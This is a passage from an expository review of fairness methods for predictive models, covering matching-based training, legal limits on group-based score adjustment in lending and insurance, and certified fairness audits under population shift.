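Two groups can have the same score distribution even when individuals in them are treated very differently. Suppose a college admits the top quarter of applicants by grades from one school and the bottom quarter from another. The two schools' distributions of admission probabilities are identical, so the W1 distance between them is zero.

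To detect such cases, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Santorella and Brown (2021), in *Everything is Relative*, measure how much the features differ between people whom the transport plan pairs by outcome. Here the plan would pair the best students of one school with the worst of the other. The result depends on how the auditor measures the distance between two people's features.

Kim, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Through Matching*, use pairings to train models. Let $T$ be a rule that pairs each person in one group with someone in the other, so that the partners together reproduce the other group's distribution. Their measure is the average difference between partners' scores:

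$$\Delta(f,T) = \mathbb E\big[\,|f(X,s) - f(T(X),s')|\,\big],$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the two groups. Any such pairing is also a transport plan between the groups' scores, so its cost is at least W1. If $\Delta$ is zero, the score distributions are equal, whichever pairing the researcher chose. Conversely, Kim and colleagues prove that every model with equal score distributions has at least one pairing that makes $\Delta$ zero, provided the features have a continuous distribution.

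An ordinary W1 penalty pairs people by score rank, even if they have nothing else in common. The method of Kim and colleagues usually pairs people with similar features. In each training step, it draws the same number of people from each group, finds the pairing with the smallest total squared distance between features, and penalises the difference in scores within each pair. If married women are mostly paired with married men, this also brings the scores of those two subgroups closer together. The aim is similar to that of conditional parity, but the strata don't have to be chosen in advance.

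The experiments compared this method with three others that had the same overall gap between men and women. "Reduction" is a form of training under a fairness constraint. The table shows the gap in selection rates within subgroups, in percentage points, averaged over five random splits. The Dutch data come from a census, and the task is to predict who has a high-level occupation. The German data describe the credit applicants from earlier experiments.

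| Subgroup | Reduction | Mean-gap penalty | Adversarial | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, married | 25.8 | 37.2 | 23.7 | 20.4 |
| Dutch, not married | 6.1 | 13.1 | 9.5 | 6.8 |
| German, older | 7.3 | 7.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| German, younger | 11.8 | 11.6 | 12.2 | 7.7 |

The overall gap was 12 points in the Dutch data and 4.5 in the German data. Matching left a smaller gap among married people than the other methods did, but that gap was still much larger than the overall one. The German results are weak evidence because the test sets had only 200 people and the standard errors were between 1.3 and 4.7 points.

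The methods also differed in whose predictions they changed. On Adult, the ordinary model predicted a high income for 2,330 men. At the same overall gap, 1,701 of these men kept that prediction with Reduction, 1,353 with adversarial training, 966 with matching and 132 with the mean-gap penalty.

Kim and colleagues count a change as undesirable if it raises a man's prediction from low to high or lowers a woman's from high to low. By this standard, matching did best among men, with no undesirable changes compared with 22 for Reduction. But the count leaves out the men whose predictions fell, 1,364 with matching and 629 with Reduction. If a high prediction meant getting a loan, more than twice as many men would lose loans with matching as with Reduction. These losses would be levelling down if no women gained.

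The choice of pairing affects the resulting model. When Kim and colleagues also required partners to have the same true label, accuracy on the Adult dataset rose from 80.6 to 81.0 per cent and the gap in true-positive rates fell from 5.2 to 4.3 points. But this requirement made the partners' features less similar, which weakens the protection for subgroups.

### Legal limits on adjusting scores by group

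Applying the barycentre formula requires knowing each person's group when the model is in use. In the insurance example, a man and a woman with the same initial prediction pay different premiums because of their sex. Charpentier and colleagues cite a 2004 EU directive that requires gender-neutral premiums and a 2022 list of six US states that forbid insurers from using gender. A strict ban on using sex in pricing would seem to prohibit the correction too, even though the correction is meant to make prices neutral.

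Two US Supreme Court justices took opposite sides in the underlying dispute. Harry Blackmun argued in 1978 that overcoming racism requires taking account of race, while John Roberts wrote in 2007 that the way to end racial discrimination is to stop discriminating by race.

Matching has the same difficulty, since the models Kim and colleagues trained take the sensitive attribute as an input. On the Adult dataset, changing only a person's recorded sex changed these models' decisions for 6.5 per cent of people, compared with 8.5 to 10.1 per cent for the other fairness methods.

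*Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* describes US lending law as of 2025. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act prohibit discrimination, and lenders cannot use attributes such as race, gender or (with limited exceptions) age in their decisions. By this description, a lender could not adjust an applicant's score by group membership. The description comes from researchers at a lender, not from a court or regulator.

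A common alternative is to use the sensitive attribute only during training, as the 2025 correction does. Such a model can still shift a person's score because the person has features typical of a group, as the theory of prediction without the sensitive attribute shows.

This may not be enough to satisfy the law. Miroshnikov and colleagues wrote in 2020 that methods which explicitly consider protected status in training or prediction are unacceptable under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The 2025 paper also describes using protected attributes directly in training as prohibited, but computing its own penalty requires group labels or estimates of them. A lender would need legal advice on whether fitting a correction this way counts as direct use.

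The 2020 paper proposes a stricter separation:

1. Estimate each person's group from their surname and address, and use the estimates to measure the gap.
2. Identify the inputs that contribute most to the gap.
3. Change how the model uses those inputs, without using the group estimates.

This avoids using group data to build the model, but step 3 can't directly minimise the gap. The lender has to measure the gap again to find out whether the change worked.

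### Auditing when the population changes

An auditor measures parity on one sample, but the model makes decisions about people outside it. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, tested how much fairness measurements depend on the sample, using eight datasets, including Adult, CelebA and HELOC, a set of applications for home equity credit. They drew 1,000 people at random, measured several fairness gaps, and repeated this 10,000 times. The gaps varied widely, especially on HELOC, both when they trained a new model on each sample and when they kept one model fixed.

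Suppose a model approves exactly half of each group. In samples of 500 people per group, about one audit in 20 would find a gap of more than 6 percentage points by chance.

Ehyaei and colleagues propose reporting the largest gap between groups over all populations within a chosen Wasserstein distance $\delta$ of the sample. In the simplest version, each person's features can move by at most $\delta$, so only people close to the decision boundary can receive a different decision. Suppose men's approval rate is 2 points higher than women's, 4 per cent of men are rejected but within $\delta$ of the boundary, and 3 per cent of women are approved but within $\delta$ of it. In the worst case, all of these men gain approval and these women lose it, so the gap grows to 9 points.

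Other versions limit the average movement instead. The program then changes the decisions that affect the gap most per unit of movement, until it reaches the limit. Changing one person's decision has a larger effect in a small group. If 50 of 1,000 people are in the minority, one changed decision shifts the approval rate by 2 percentage points in the minority and by about 0.1 in the majority. A low worst-case gap is therefore much harder to certify when the minority is small.

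With a large enough sample, there is a high probability that the worst-case gap is at least as large as the true gap. The guarantee covers every model in the chosen class at once, so it also applies to a model trained on the same sample. The required sample size depends on constants that an auditor usually doesn't know.

In a test on HELOC, Ehyaei and colleagues trained 10,000 models on samples of 1,000 people. The worst-case estimate usually exceeded the gap on the full dataset, which shows that it can protect against sampling error. But the samples all came from that dataset, so the test did not include a real change in the population, such as applicants from a later year.

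The certificate also assumes that the share of each combination of group and label stays fixed, so it doesn't cover label shift. Suppose a lender approves 90 per cent of people who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not. If a recession reduces the share of women who would repay from 60 to 50 per cent, women's approval rate falls from 62 to 55 per cent. The gap with men could grow by 7 points, even if the certificate guaranteed a smaller change.

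### What outcome data would add

These studies can show whose scores a correction would change and by how much, but not whether those people would be better off, because that depends on what happens after the decision.

The barycentre correction keeps total premiums equal to expected claims only if the same people stay insured, but customers can leave. If a quarter of the women left because of higher prices, the average claim rate in the portfolio would rise from 8.67 to 8.72 per cent, and premiums would fall short of expected claims by about 0.5 per cent. That is a small loss, but the data don't show how many women would leave or whether they would find cheaper cover elsewhere.

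In lending, the main question is whether newly approved applicants repay. Kim and colleagues discuss the danger of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a lender could satisfy parity by approving the least creditworthy members of a group, whose defaults would then seem to justify rejecting the group in future. The count of undesirable changes is meant to measure this risk, but it is reliable only if the ordinary model correctly predicts who is qualified. If those predictions are biased, some of the changes counted as undesirable may be corrections.

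A lender that deployed a corrected model could follow the people it newly approved and record their repayments. To learn whether applicants below the threshold would repay, it could also approve a small random sample of them, though some would default. Repayment records would not show what happened to people who lost access to credit, so a study of harm would also have to follow rejected applicants.
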